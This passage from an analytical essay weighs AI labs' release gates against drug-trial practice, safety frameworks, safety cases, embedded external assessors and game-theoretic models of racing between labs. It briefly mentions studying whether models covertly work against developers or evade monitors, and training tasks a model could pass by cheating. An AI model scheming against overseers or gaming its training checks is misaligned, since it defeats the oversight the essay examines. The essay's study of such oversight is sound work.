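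A lower pass mark at young companies explains both findings, while worse drugs alone would not explain why these companies promoted more of them after phase 1. The pattern was also stronger among young companies with plenty of cash, which is evidence against a desperate need for money as the cause. Guedj and Scharfstein blamed managers who did not want to abandon their only viable product. Nobody assigned drugs to companies at random, though, so differences in skill or in the kind of drug could account for part of the gap.

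An AI lab with one flagship model is in a similar position. Stopping a release is easier when another model is nearly ready, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 seven weeks later.

In 2002 the drug company Eli Lilly set up Chorus, a small, separate unit that takes new drugs only as far as the first good evidence of whether they work. Chorus does not sell the drugs that survive, so its staff have little reason to protect a weak one. *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (Bonabeau, Bodick and Armstrong, 2008) reported that Chorus used a tenth of Lilly's early-stage spending but delivered a much larger share of the drugs heading for late trials, almost twice as fast as the standard process and at less than a third of the cost.

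These figures come partly from people who worked at Lilly, and the company did not assign drugs to Chorus at random. Chorus also ran leaner studies and hired outside contractors, either of which could have saved time and money without any change in incentives. The case suggests that a separate testing unit can work and may be cheaper, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from independence.

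### What deadlines do to decisions

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return aims to finish its reviews by set deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks before these deadlines. In the original analysis, drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal of drugs approved at other times. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because withdrawals are rare.

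FDA staff disputed the data in the same journal. The cause is also uncertain, since a drug with a difficult safety record takes longer to review and so tends to reach the deadline even if nobody rushes. A larger follow-up in 2012 by Carpenter and other co-authors again linked approvals just before the deadline with later safety problems, and found signs that deadlines cut short the final deliberations. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

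Launch dates may put similar pressure on AI labs. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in October 2026 that the company's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's account is one insider's judgement. A lab could check it by comparing the incident rates of models it approved in the last days before a planned launch with those of models it approved earlier.

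### Who decides at the three labs

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. Company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Employees can request a summary of the results and the group's recommendation.

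This version of the framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month earlier, as its head of safety left, the company had merged safety and research under a new vice president (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). A merger can give safety staff earlier access to training runs. It also puts the people who build a model and the people who test it under the same executive.

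The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the release decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". They had to report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors, before going ahead. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so the roles may have changed. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an internal governance body to judge the safety argument adequate before a model that reaches one of its capability thresholds becomes generally available.

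Under all three policies, company executives or internal bodies have the final say. The policies differ mainly in who else learns of the decision before the release.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to justify both development and deployment. A safety case has to state the claim, the reasons for believing it and the evidence for each reason, whereas a list of test scores leaves the reader to work out what follows from them.

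For example, a lab might claim that outsiders can't use its model to build a biological weapon. The *Preparedness Framework* lists three possible ways to support such a claim: the model refuses and resists attempts to get round the refusal, monitors catch misuse before it goes far, or only trustworthy people have access. For each safeguard, OpenAI has to choose how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach. A reviewer can then ask which claims would no longer be supported if one measurement proved wrong.

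OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 apply this approach to reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, each case must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For instance, a lab must show that it has fixed training tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and that it keeps tamper-proof records of the model's actions.

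OpenAI's rules about who challenges, approves and answers for the case are more unusual. Once the case is ready, another member of staff looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The senior leader responsible for the run answers for the case in performance reviews. If a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

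Letting any one reviewer block a release stops more dangerous models than a majority vote does, but it also stops more safe ones. Suppose each of three reviewers independently objects to half of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A single-reviewer veto would then stop 87.5% of dangerous models and about 14% of safe ones, compared with 50% and about 0.7% under a majority vote.

| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Average loss, 10% dangerous | Average loss, 1.22% dangerous |
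|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can veto | 87.5% | 14.3% | 30.3 | 16.2 |
| Two of three must object | 50% | 0.7% | 70.7 | 9.3 |

The losses in the table assume, as in the running illustration, that a wrong release loses 1,400 and a wrong stop loses 100. Individual vetoes are better when the chance of danger is above about 2.5%, so they suit early gates and unfamiliar models. They stop too many safe releases when a model has already passed a good test. Real reviewers discuss the case and often share a view, so the two rules differ less in practice than in the table.

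Reviewers must also feel free to object. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, including a co-lead of its safety-case programme, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that unclear rules and sudden dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, but a dissent report is weak evidence if its writer fears for their job, whatever the formal procedure.

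### Outside assessors inside the company

Outsiders can check a safety case without depending on the lab for promotion. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations.

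| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing checks missed | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December, without pay |
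| Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models | Training runs, as they happen | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce has much better access than outsiders usually get. It can read models' raw reasoning, records of earlier training runs and safety-case documents. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also lists the limits. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although the safety committee of OpenAI's board will get the full report.

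Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction weakens its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain as essential. But Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Altman had promised employee-level access on 12 September. Researchers told NPR that the pilot fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz made the same complaint in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

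For a release decision, timing matters as much as access. Transluce's public findings will cover only models already released, so they can improve the next gate but can't inform the public about a model still awaiting release. The published terms also give Transluce no vote on releases. Its influence before a launch depends on whether the safety committee reads the unredacted findings and acts on them. Whether an outsider should have the legal power to block a release is a separate question.

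### A procedure for each gate

The lab should write down its stopping conditions before testing begins. For gate two in the illustration, these might be a maximum rate of serious incidents per 10,000 partner tasks, a minimum time for skilled attackers to break the safeguards, and a list of findings that would stop the release regardless of other results. The document should also state the assumed benefit and harm, so that anyone can recalculate the pass mark.

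The testers and the product's owner should then each record how likely they think the model is to pass, and how likely it is to be dangerous. These forecasts show whether the test could change anyone's mind. Over time, they can also be compared with results to assess each forecaster's judgement. If a product team gives each of its models a 95% chance of passing and 5 of 20 fail, the team is almost certainly overconfident, because five or more failures would occur in only about 1 in 400 such records if the forecasts were accurate.

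The testers' pay, promotion and reporting line should not depend on the launch. But they need a reason to care about wrongly stopping safe models, because a unit that gets blamed only for disasters can protect itself by stopping everything. In the illustration, stopping everything would lose the plan's entire value of 69.3. The lab should therefore investigate stopped models and report both kinds of error, stopping safe models and releasing unsafe ones.

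On the decision date, the default should be to stay at the current stage. A reviewer who needs another week should not have to justify the delay to the sales team.

Last, the lab should log every exception, including who allowed it, why, and what happened afterwards. Randomly waiving one in ten stops at gate one would nearly double the number of dangerous models released per 10,000 candidates, from 100 to 190, and cut the value of the one-gate plan from 62 to 50.3. A waiver is worthwhile only if managers can pick out stopped models with less than a 6.7% chance of being dangerous, which the lab can check against the log.

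### The case against rigid rules

People who write rules in advance don't know what the next model will do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions for halting development in the early safety policies, but a policy can state clearly when to stop without making clear what would allow work to resume. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but on 7 August 2026 it judged that Astra might have done so. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, which meant it was setting the standard for a model it had already finished.

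Writing the standard earlier might not have helped OpenAI. A standard from 2025 would probably have relied on benchmarks that are now too easy for Astra, and it might have omitted the failures that later mattered most. GPT-6.1 Astra could easily have passed a checklist of capability scores, but OpenAI held it back partly because of its conduct.

Fixed rules also encourage teams that know the exact cut-off to retrain a model until it scores just above it. A rule that stops too many harmless releases soon loses support, so managers start to treat exceptions as routine.

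These are good reasons not to automate the decision, but weaker reasons not to write down the pass mark. A lab can write it down and keep most of the benefits of judgement by making it easier to stop a release than to approve one. Senior reviewers could stop a model for an unlisted reason, but releasing a model that had met a stopping condition would require a written exception. Because stopping a release also has drawbacks, a veto should lapse after a few weeks unless the reviewer renews it with evidence or names the test that would settle the matter.

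## Judging when competition has destroyed the value of waiting

The pass mark B/H is calculated as if the benefit of release were fixed. For a lab with rivals, that benefit may shrink because somebody else releases a similar model while the lab is still testing. Preemption means acting early because a rival might otherwise act first. Fear of being preempted can be a good reason to shorten a gate, depending on what the lab would lose by coming second, how likely it is to come second, and what share of the harm from a bad release it counts as its own.

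### Why rivals move too early

Suppose two labs can each release a similar model. The first to release earns 10 if it does so in month 1, 20 in month 2, and so on up to 60 in month 6. The second earns 20 no matter when the first releases. A lab with no rival would wait until month 6. A lab with a rival would rather release in month 5 and earn 50 than come second a month later and earn 20. The rival can work this out too, so it plans to release in month 4, and the labs keep choosing earlier dates to beat each other. They stop at month 2, when releasing first and releasing second are both worth 20.

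Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption equalises two firms' profits in this way. The result does not extend to markets with more firms, so it fits a duopoly better than the market for AI models. They also found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms may adopt late and together. In the example, suppose a joint release in month 6 would earn each lab 55. Moving alone in month 5 would earn only 50, so a lab that expects its rival to wait should wait as well. If a joint release would earn each lab only 40, each would do better by moving first, and they would not both wait until month 6.

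Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of the option to wait. A firm without competitors waits until it expects a large profit, while competing firms invest at very close to zero net present value. According to *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information*, when firms don't know their rivals' costs, the best time to invest is anywhere between the break-even point and the point a monopolist would choose, depending on how much of a threat competitors pose.

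In Grenadier's model, competition removes the value of waiting, but firms still avoid projects they expect to lose money on. This offers little reassurance about AI, because a release can be profitable for the lab and still do more harm than good overall, as in the running illustration.

### When rivals both hold back

The pressure to preempt a rival is weaker if moving first only starts a race. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000 working paper; final version 2002) models two firms that can each pay K to begin research on the same patent. Once a firm begins, it makes the discovery at a random time, at rate h per year, and the first to succeed gets the patent. Meanwhile, the patent's value rises and falls.

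A firm that starts early may win before its rival has begun. But once it starts, the rival has less reason to wait because the prize may soon be gone, so the head start may be short. Each firm may therefore hold back for fear of setting off the race. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away near the end.

If the patent's value has no trend, a firm without rivals starts research when that value reaches

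M × K × (r + h)/h

where r is the interest rate and M is a margin for uncertainty. With interest at 5%, M is 2.5 if the value has a volatility of 30% a year and 5.4 if it has a volatility of 60%. Two firms that hold back and then start together wait for a higher value, M × K × (r + 2h)/h, because each may lose the race after paying for it. The table applies Weeds's formulas to an investment of 10.

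| | Steady value, fast research | Volatile value, slow research |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility per year | 30% | 60% |
| Discovery rate per year, h | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Value at which a lone firm breaks even | 12.5 | 20 |
| Value at which a firm without rivals starts | 31 | 108 |
| First firm starts, if rivals preempt | 14 | 51 |
| Second firm starts, if rivals preempt | 34 | 105 |
| Both start, if rivals hold back | Not stable | 162 |

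In the first column, the first firm starts barely above break-even, much as in Grenadier's model. In the second, both rivals can wait until the patent is worth 162, which is later than a firm with no competitors would start. One firm could still preempt the other at 51 if both expect this to happen, but Weeds considers joint waiting the more reasonable prediction because both firms do better.

An AI release belongs nearer the first column if users quickly settle on whichever model comes first, and nearer the second if the first release mainly provokes others to follow. GPT-2 partly fit the second column, since several other developers also held back their large models in 2019. But the firms in Weeds's model wait for a better market, and nothing in the model makes them use the time for safety. Their waiting also ends in a burst of activity. If several labs held back and then released in the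 same week, outside defenders would face every new model at once.

### How much lost benefit gate one can bear

Suppose that running gate one means losing a fraction ℓ of the benefit of general release, and that the lab counts a share s of the harm as its own. With the numbers of the running illustration,

value with gate one = 82 × (1 − ℓ) − 15s − 5

value of releasing now = 100 − 150s

Gate one pays if the first value is larger than both the second and zero, since the lab could also shelve the model.

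| Share of harm borne | Best choice without gate one | Value of that choice | Largest loss of benefit at which gate one still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Shelve the model | 0 | 76% |
| 50% | Release now | 25 | 54% |
| 20% | Release now | 70 | 5% |
| Below 17% | Release now | Over 74 | None |

A lab that bears all the harm could lose three-quarters of its market by testing first and still be right to test. If a lab bears less than 17% of the harm, it would skip testing even if it had no competitors.

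To use the table, a lab has to estimate ℓ. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* describes a simple method that treats a rival's entry as a random event that suddenly lowers the project's profit. Suppose gate one takes two months, a rival has a 10% chance of releasing in each month, and the lab would lose 40% of its benefit if the rival released first. The chance of that happening is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so the expected loss is 7.6%. A lab can tolerate this loss if it bears more than about 22% of the harm. A lab bearing half the harm could tolerate a much larger loss, but 7.6% is too much for a lab bearing a fifth.

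The same method shows how long gate one could last against this rival before skipping it became the better choice.

| Share of harm borne | If coming second loses 40% of the benefit | If coming second loses everything |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No limit | 13 months |
| 50% | No limit | 7 months |
| 20% | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |

"No limit" means that even certain defeat by the rival would not justify skipping the gate. Real delays have other costs too, but the share of harm that the lab counts matters far more here than the rival does. So when a lab says that competition leaves it no time to test, an outsider should first ask how much of the possible damage the lab would pay for.

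Competition can destroy the value of gate two much more easily. For a lab that bears all the harm, the gate stops being worthwhile once the benefit of general release falls by 19.5%, and the illustration already assumes a fall of 10%. If the same rival also threatened the lab during gate two, the limited release could last just under three months. A lab in a race should expect to give up its later, less productive gates first, but giving up all its gates at once would be a mistake.

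*Strategic investment under uncertainty* points out a limitation of this method, which is that it doesn't explain why the rival enters. The 10% figure for the rival may depend on what the lab does. If the lab's release would prompt the rival to rush out its own model, the lab gains less by releasing early than the calculation suggests.

### When a rival would do the same harm

A lab may count all the harm and still argue that its own restraint achieves nothing, because another lab will soon release an equally dangerous model. Let q be the chance that a rival will cause the same harm whatever the lab does. The lab's release then adds only 1 − q of the harm, and 1 − q replaces s in the formulas above.

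A lab that cares about everyone but thinks the harm is 80% likely to happen anyway acts like a lab that bears a fifth of the harm. It would tolerate a loss of only 5% before skipping gate one. If it thought the harm was more than 83% likely to happen anyway, it would not run the gate at all.

The arithmetic is correct, but q has to meet strict conditions. The rival's model must be dangerous whenever the lab's own is, and a second dangerous release must add nothing to the first. Both fail if the labs' models have different flaws, or if a second model gives attackers another way in. The gate may also reveal a flaw that the lab could report to its rival, which would lower q.

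One of the two possible mistakes is also much worse than the other. Suppose the lab faces the 7.6% loss from the earlier example. If q is 20% but the lab believes it is 85% and releases at once, it gives up a plan worth 59 for one worth −20 and ends up 79 worse off. If q is 85% but the lab believes it is 20% and runs the gate, it ends up only 9 worse off. If these are the only two possible values of q, the lab should skip the gate only if it is about 90% sure that q is 85%.

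If two labs reason this way, each may skip its gate because it expects the other to do so, and both forecasts then come true. Neither lab would have caused the harm if it had trusted the other to stop.

### How shared disaster drops out of Tan's race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, makes this problem the centre of a theory. Two players race to deploy an AI system worth V. The leader pays an investment cost I and, if the system is safe, keeps all but a share S of its value, which goes to the follower. The chance of safety is π. An unsafe system costs each player D, whoever deployed it. The payoffs are

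leader: L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: F = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers leading to following when L is greater than F. Subtracting one from the other gives

L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I

The disaster term has disappeared, because the follower suffers the disaster just as much as the leader. Each player therefore deploys once V reaches

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

A player who simply asked whether deployment was better than nothing would wait until L was positive, which requires

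V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

With an investment of 10, a follower's share of 0.1, a chance of safety of 0.8 and a disaster cost of 500, the players deploy at a value of 15.6, although deployment breaks even only at 152.8. At 15.6, the leader and the follower each expect to lose about 99.

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". The printed condition for its existence, D > (πV(1 − 2S) − I)/(1 − π), doesn't follow from the thresholds, since it contains V and neither of them does. Setting V_P below V_S and simplifying gives instead

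D > S × I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

With these numbers, the disaster cost D only has to exceed 6.25, which is less than the cost of the investment. The error doesn't change the thresholds. If anything, it understates how easily the region arises, because any disaster cost above zero is enough when the follower gets nothing.

Tan concludes that the size of the disaster cannot deter the players, and that a smaller "warning shot" disaster would not slow them down. A player who believes its own system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. Tan calls this the saviour premium, which equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. If the follower gets nothing, an advantage of two percentage points is worth 10 in this example. That offsets the whole investment cost, so the player would deploy a system of any value at all.

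### Putting joint waiting back into the model

The comparison of L with F is right for a player who is certain that its rival will deploy if it does not, but it leaves out the case in which both wait. In that case, nobody pays for the investment, nobody wins the prize and there is no disaster, so we can count the payoff as zero.

Let x be the chance that the rival deploys if the player waits. Waiting is then worth xF, and deploying is worth L. Both L and F are negative inside Tan's region, so the player should wait if x is below L/F.

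| Value of the system | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Wait if the rival's chance of deploying is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6 | −98.8 | −98.8 | 100% |
| 50 | −74 | −96 | 77% |
| 100 | −38 | −92 | 41% |
| 150 | −2 | −88 | 2% |

Once joint waiting is possible, the players face a problem of trust. Throughout the region, expecting a race still leads both players to race, but expecting restraint now leads both to wait. The size of the disaster, D, also matters again. For a system worth 50, raising D from 500 to 5,000 raises the limit on x from 77% to 98%, so a player should hold back even if its rival is almost certain to go ahead. A warning shot that made both players expect a worse disaster could therefore slow them down, contrary to Tan's conclusion.

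Tan acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, from the research organisation RAND, in which a large enough disaster makes mutual restraint stable. Tan replies that their model describes players who have not yet started, whereas in a race already under way the rival accelerates by default. This amounts to assuming that x is close to 1. That may be true at some moments, but it is a claim about what rivals believe, which the algebra can't establish.

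Waiting could be worthwhile even if it ends in the same race. Suppose the system is worth 100 and a delay lets safety research raise the chance of safety from 0.8 to 0.9. The average of the two players' payoffs then rises from −65 to −10. Tan's thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, so they omit this gain.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race between two firms that can each slow down at any time. Each firm chooses a speed between zero and one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. The firms' choices depend on the "effective hazard", a single number that summarises the risk of racing from a safe start.

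| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Firms race |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Constant racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace is |

Greater danger therefore favours restraint, the opposite of Tan's result, because a firm that slows down can rely partly on its rival's own wish to survive. In the middle range, the firms may still end up racing, and neither can prevent that alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too.

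Two features of the model make it less reassuring for AI. If the firms are already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Restraint also depends on the disaster hurting the firms. If an AI model harms only outsiders and its developer stays in business, the hazard that matters to the firms is low, which puts them in the first row. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden internal models make restraint harder to sustain in the middle range, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

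Trust matters even more when a firm that stops can't restart. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that if firms see immediately when a rival stops, there is a limit to how far any of them will go. If they find out slowly, racing until disaster can become self-fulfilling. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, racing until disaster is the only outcome.

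Labs' leaders describe their position in similar terms. When asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Such statements don't commit either lab to anything, so they are weak evidence of what it would do. But they fit a problem of trust between labs better than a race in which the danger has no bearing on labs' decisions.

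### What racing did to the quality of protein research

Races among scientists are easier to measure than races among AI labs. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied researchers who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database records when each team collected its data and how well its structure fits those data, an objective measure of quality.

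Hill and Stein used facts known in advance to predict how many citations each structure would attract. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 60% more likely to be part of a race between teams. Researchers finished them more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

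Promising proteins might be harder to work on, which could also explain the lower quality, but controlling for protein size reduced the effect on quality by only a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups that aimed to cover as many proteins as possible and cared less about publishing first. These groups took slightly longer over promising proteins, and the quality of their work fell about two-fifths as much as other researchers' did. By this comparison, competition accounts for roughly three-fifths of the quality gap. In a separate survey experiment, scientists from several fields said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks on a project when told it was more competitive.

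The penalty for losing was moderate. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that teams in second place were nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations. Only about 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were part of a recorded race, though that count may miss teams that gave up. Scientists still rushed, as the running illustration would predict for people who bear few of the consequences of a poor result.

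Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by repeating the work. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. But a rushed AI model may do harm that later repairs can't undo. The study is therefore good evidence that competition shortens checks, but not a good guide to how much harm shorter checks would cause in AI.

### Learning from a rival's failure

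A company that comes second can also learn from its rival's failures, an advantage that most race models leave out. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, examined how drug companies react when a competitor's project fails. A failure could encourage a company to continue, because it has one fewer rival, or to stop, because its own drug may have the same defect. Krieger found that the second effect was stronger. Companies more than doubled their rate of ending projects after a competitor failed in the same market with the same technology.

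An AI lab could learn from a rival's release in the same way. Suppose the release would show for certain whether this kind of model is dangerous. A lab that let its rival go first would release in the 90% of cases where the model was safe. After the 40% loss for coming second, it would earn 60 each time, or 54 on average. Running gate one against the rival in the earlier example is worth about 56, so the lab would lose only about 2 by waiting.

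The comparison makes waiting look better than it is, since one release seldom settles whether a model is dangerous, and the public bears the harm if the rival's model turns out badly. The rival may also hide what went wrong, because a competitor could save money by learning from its failure. And if every lab waits for another to go first, there is no release to learn from. Still, a lab overstates the cost of its gate if it counts only the sales it would lose to a faster rival and ignores what it could learn from the rival's release.

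### Clauses about rivals in the labs' own rules

Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

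This is a conditional version of the argument that a rival would do the same harm anyway. The first condition requires evidence about q, and the third concerns how much harm OpenAI's own release would add. The clause applies only after a rival has released its system, so OpenAI can't invoke it based on a rumour. This removes much of the danger of self-fulfilling forecasts.

The last condition is weaker than it looks, because if the least careful developer repeatedly lowers its standards, OpenAI can lower its own each time and still be stricter. OpenAI also judges the overall risk itself, when it stands to gain from a lenient answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the clause came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said automation had helped it strike "a good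 balance".

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. This argument applies Tan's saviour premium as policy, and it has some force, because a careful lab's pause could do harm if it left the frontier to reckless ones. But every lab can believe it is the careful one. A promise to pause is also most useful when rivals are pressing ahead, which is when a lab following this argument would abandon it.

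The promise may also have affected what rivals did. In the example with a system worth 50, a player should wait if its rival's chance of deploying is below 77%. If a rival's public commitment lowers the player's estimate of that chance from 80% to 70%, the player's best choice changes from deploying to waiting, and withdrawing the commitment changes it back. How much Anthropic's decision weakened its rivals' reasons to wait depends on whether they had ever believed that it would stop. They may have given the promise little weight, because a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes.

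A lab that wants to keep a clause of this kind should at least make it possible to check. Before it shortens a gate, it could record the expected loss from coming second, the chance that a rival will release in each month of testing, and the share of the harm that would happen even if the lab waited. People who don't answer for the product's sales should make the last estimate, because a high figure can justify almost any release. If the rival then doesn't release, or its model turns out to be harmless, the lab will know how far to trust the same argument next time.

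## Designing rules that keep waiting worthwhile

A lab that makes these estimates honestly may still conclude that it would lose too much by waiting, because its rivals won't wait. Drug companies also race each other, but they spend years on trials because the law protects a company that waits.

### What protects a drug company

The most important protection is the rule that nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so a careful company can't lose the market to one that skips the trials. A patent also lets the company stop others from making the same compound until 20 years after it applies. A third protection, regulatory exclusivity, delays copies that rely on the original company's trial data, usually for five years for a new chemical drug and 12 for a biological one.

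A long trial doesn't shorten a drug's exclusivity, which starts when the FDA approves it, but it does use up patent time, because the patent clock usually starts before the trials do. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied how this loss of patent time affects cancer research, where trials that measure survival take longer if patients live longer. One trial in advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, while one in early prostate cancer took 18. Across cancers, each ten-percentage-point rise in a patient group's five-year survival rate was associated with about 9% less investment in research.

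The pattern was weaker in publicly funded trials and absent in blood cancers, where companies can often use surrogate endpoints that show results early. This suggests that the pattern doesn't just reflect a preference for helping the sickest patients. Budish and co-authors estimate the loss at about 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed in 2003. That total depends on many assumptions, and part of the pattern could be due to impatient investors as well as the patent clock.

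American law extends a drug's patent by half the time spent in trials and all the time spent in FDA review. The extension can't exceed five years or leave more than 14 years of patent after approval. A company that applies for its patent on the first day of a six-year trial, followed by a one-year review, has 14 years of patent left at approval. If the trial takes 14 years instead, it has 10.

AI labs lack three protections that drug developers have. Patents seldom stop a rival from training a comparable model, no regulator holds back imitators, and no US statute requires approval before release. Models also go out of date within months, so two months of testing can use up a quarter of a model's commercial life.

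Exclusivity would be a poor rule to copy from drug development, because it would give one company control of a capability that many people need. Requiring every lab to pass the same gate would protect a careful lab without creating a monopoly. In the running illustration, a lab that bears a fifth of the harm skips gate one if testing would reduce its benefit by more than 5%. With the rival from the last section, testing would reduce it by 7.6%. Most of that loss would disappear if the rival also had to spend two months at the gate. With no loss, testing is worth 74 to the lab, compared with 70 for immediate release. Even then, a lab that bears less than 17% of the harm would want to skip the test, so the rule needs enforcement, or liability that makes the lab bear more of the harm.

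### Qi's model of release timing

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, compares rules for two labs whose models improve with development time. At time t, quality is q = 1 − e^(−γt), where γ is the learning rate. A lab that releases then earns

e^(−rt) × q × its market share

where r is the interest rate. The first lab to release gets 70% of the market and the other gets 30%. Each release also does harm of (1 − q)², so a better model does less harm.

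With γ = 1 and r = 0.1, a lab without rivals releases at time ln 11, or 2.40, when quality has reached 0.91. A lab that comes second also does best to release at 2.40, for a payoff of 0.215. Releasing first becomes worth that much at time 0.38, when quality is only 0.32, and the threat of preemption makes the first release happen that early. The best release time for society is 2.64.

| Rule | Release time | Quality | Social value, by Qi's measure |
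|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.59 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Voluntary commitments that rivals believe | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Fixed delay of 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.17 | −1.14 |

A minimum quality standard works because it removes the advantage of rushing. If neither lab may release a model with quality below 0.93, and reaching that level takes until time 2.64, neither can gain by moving earlier. Voluntary commitments work almost as well, but only if rivals can see a breach and punish it.

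The figures for no rule wrongly assume that both labs release at 0.38. The labs would then split the market and earn 0.153 each, but either could earn 0.215 by waiting until 2.40. The model therefore implies that one lab releases early and the other late, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's work. Correcting this raises the social value without any rule from −0.59 to about 0.06.

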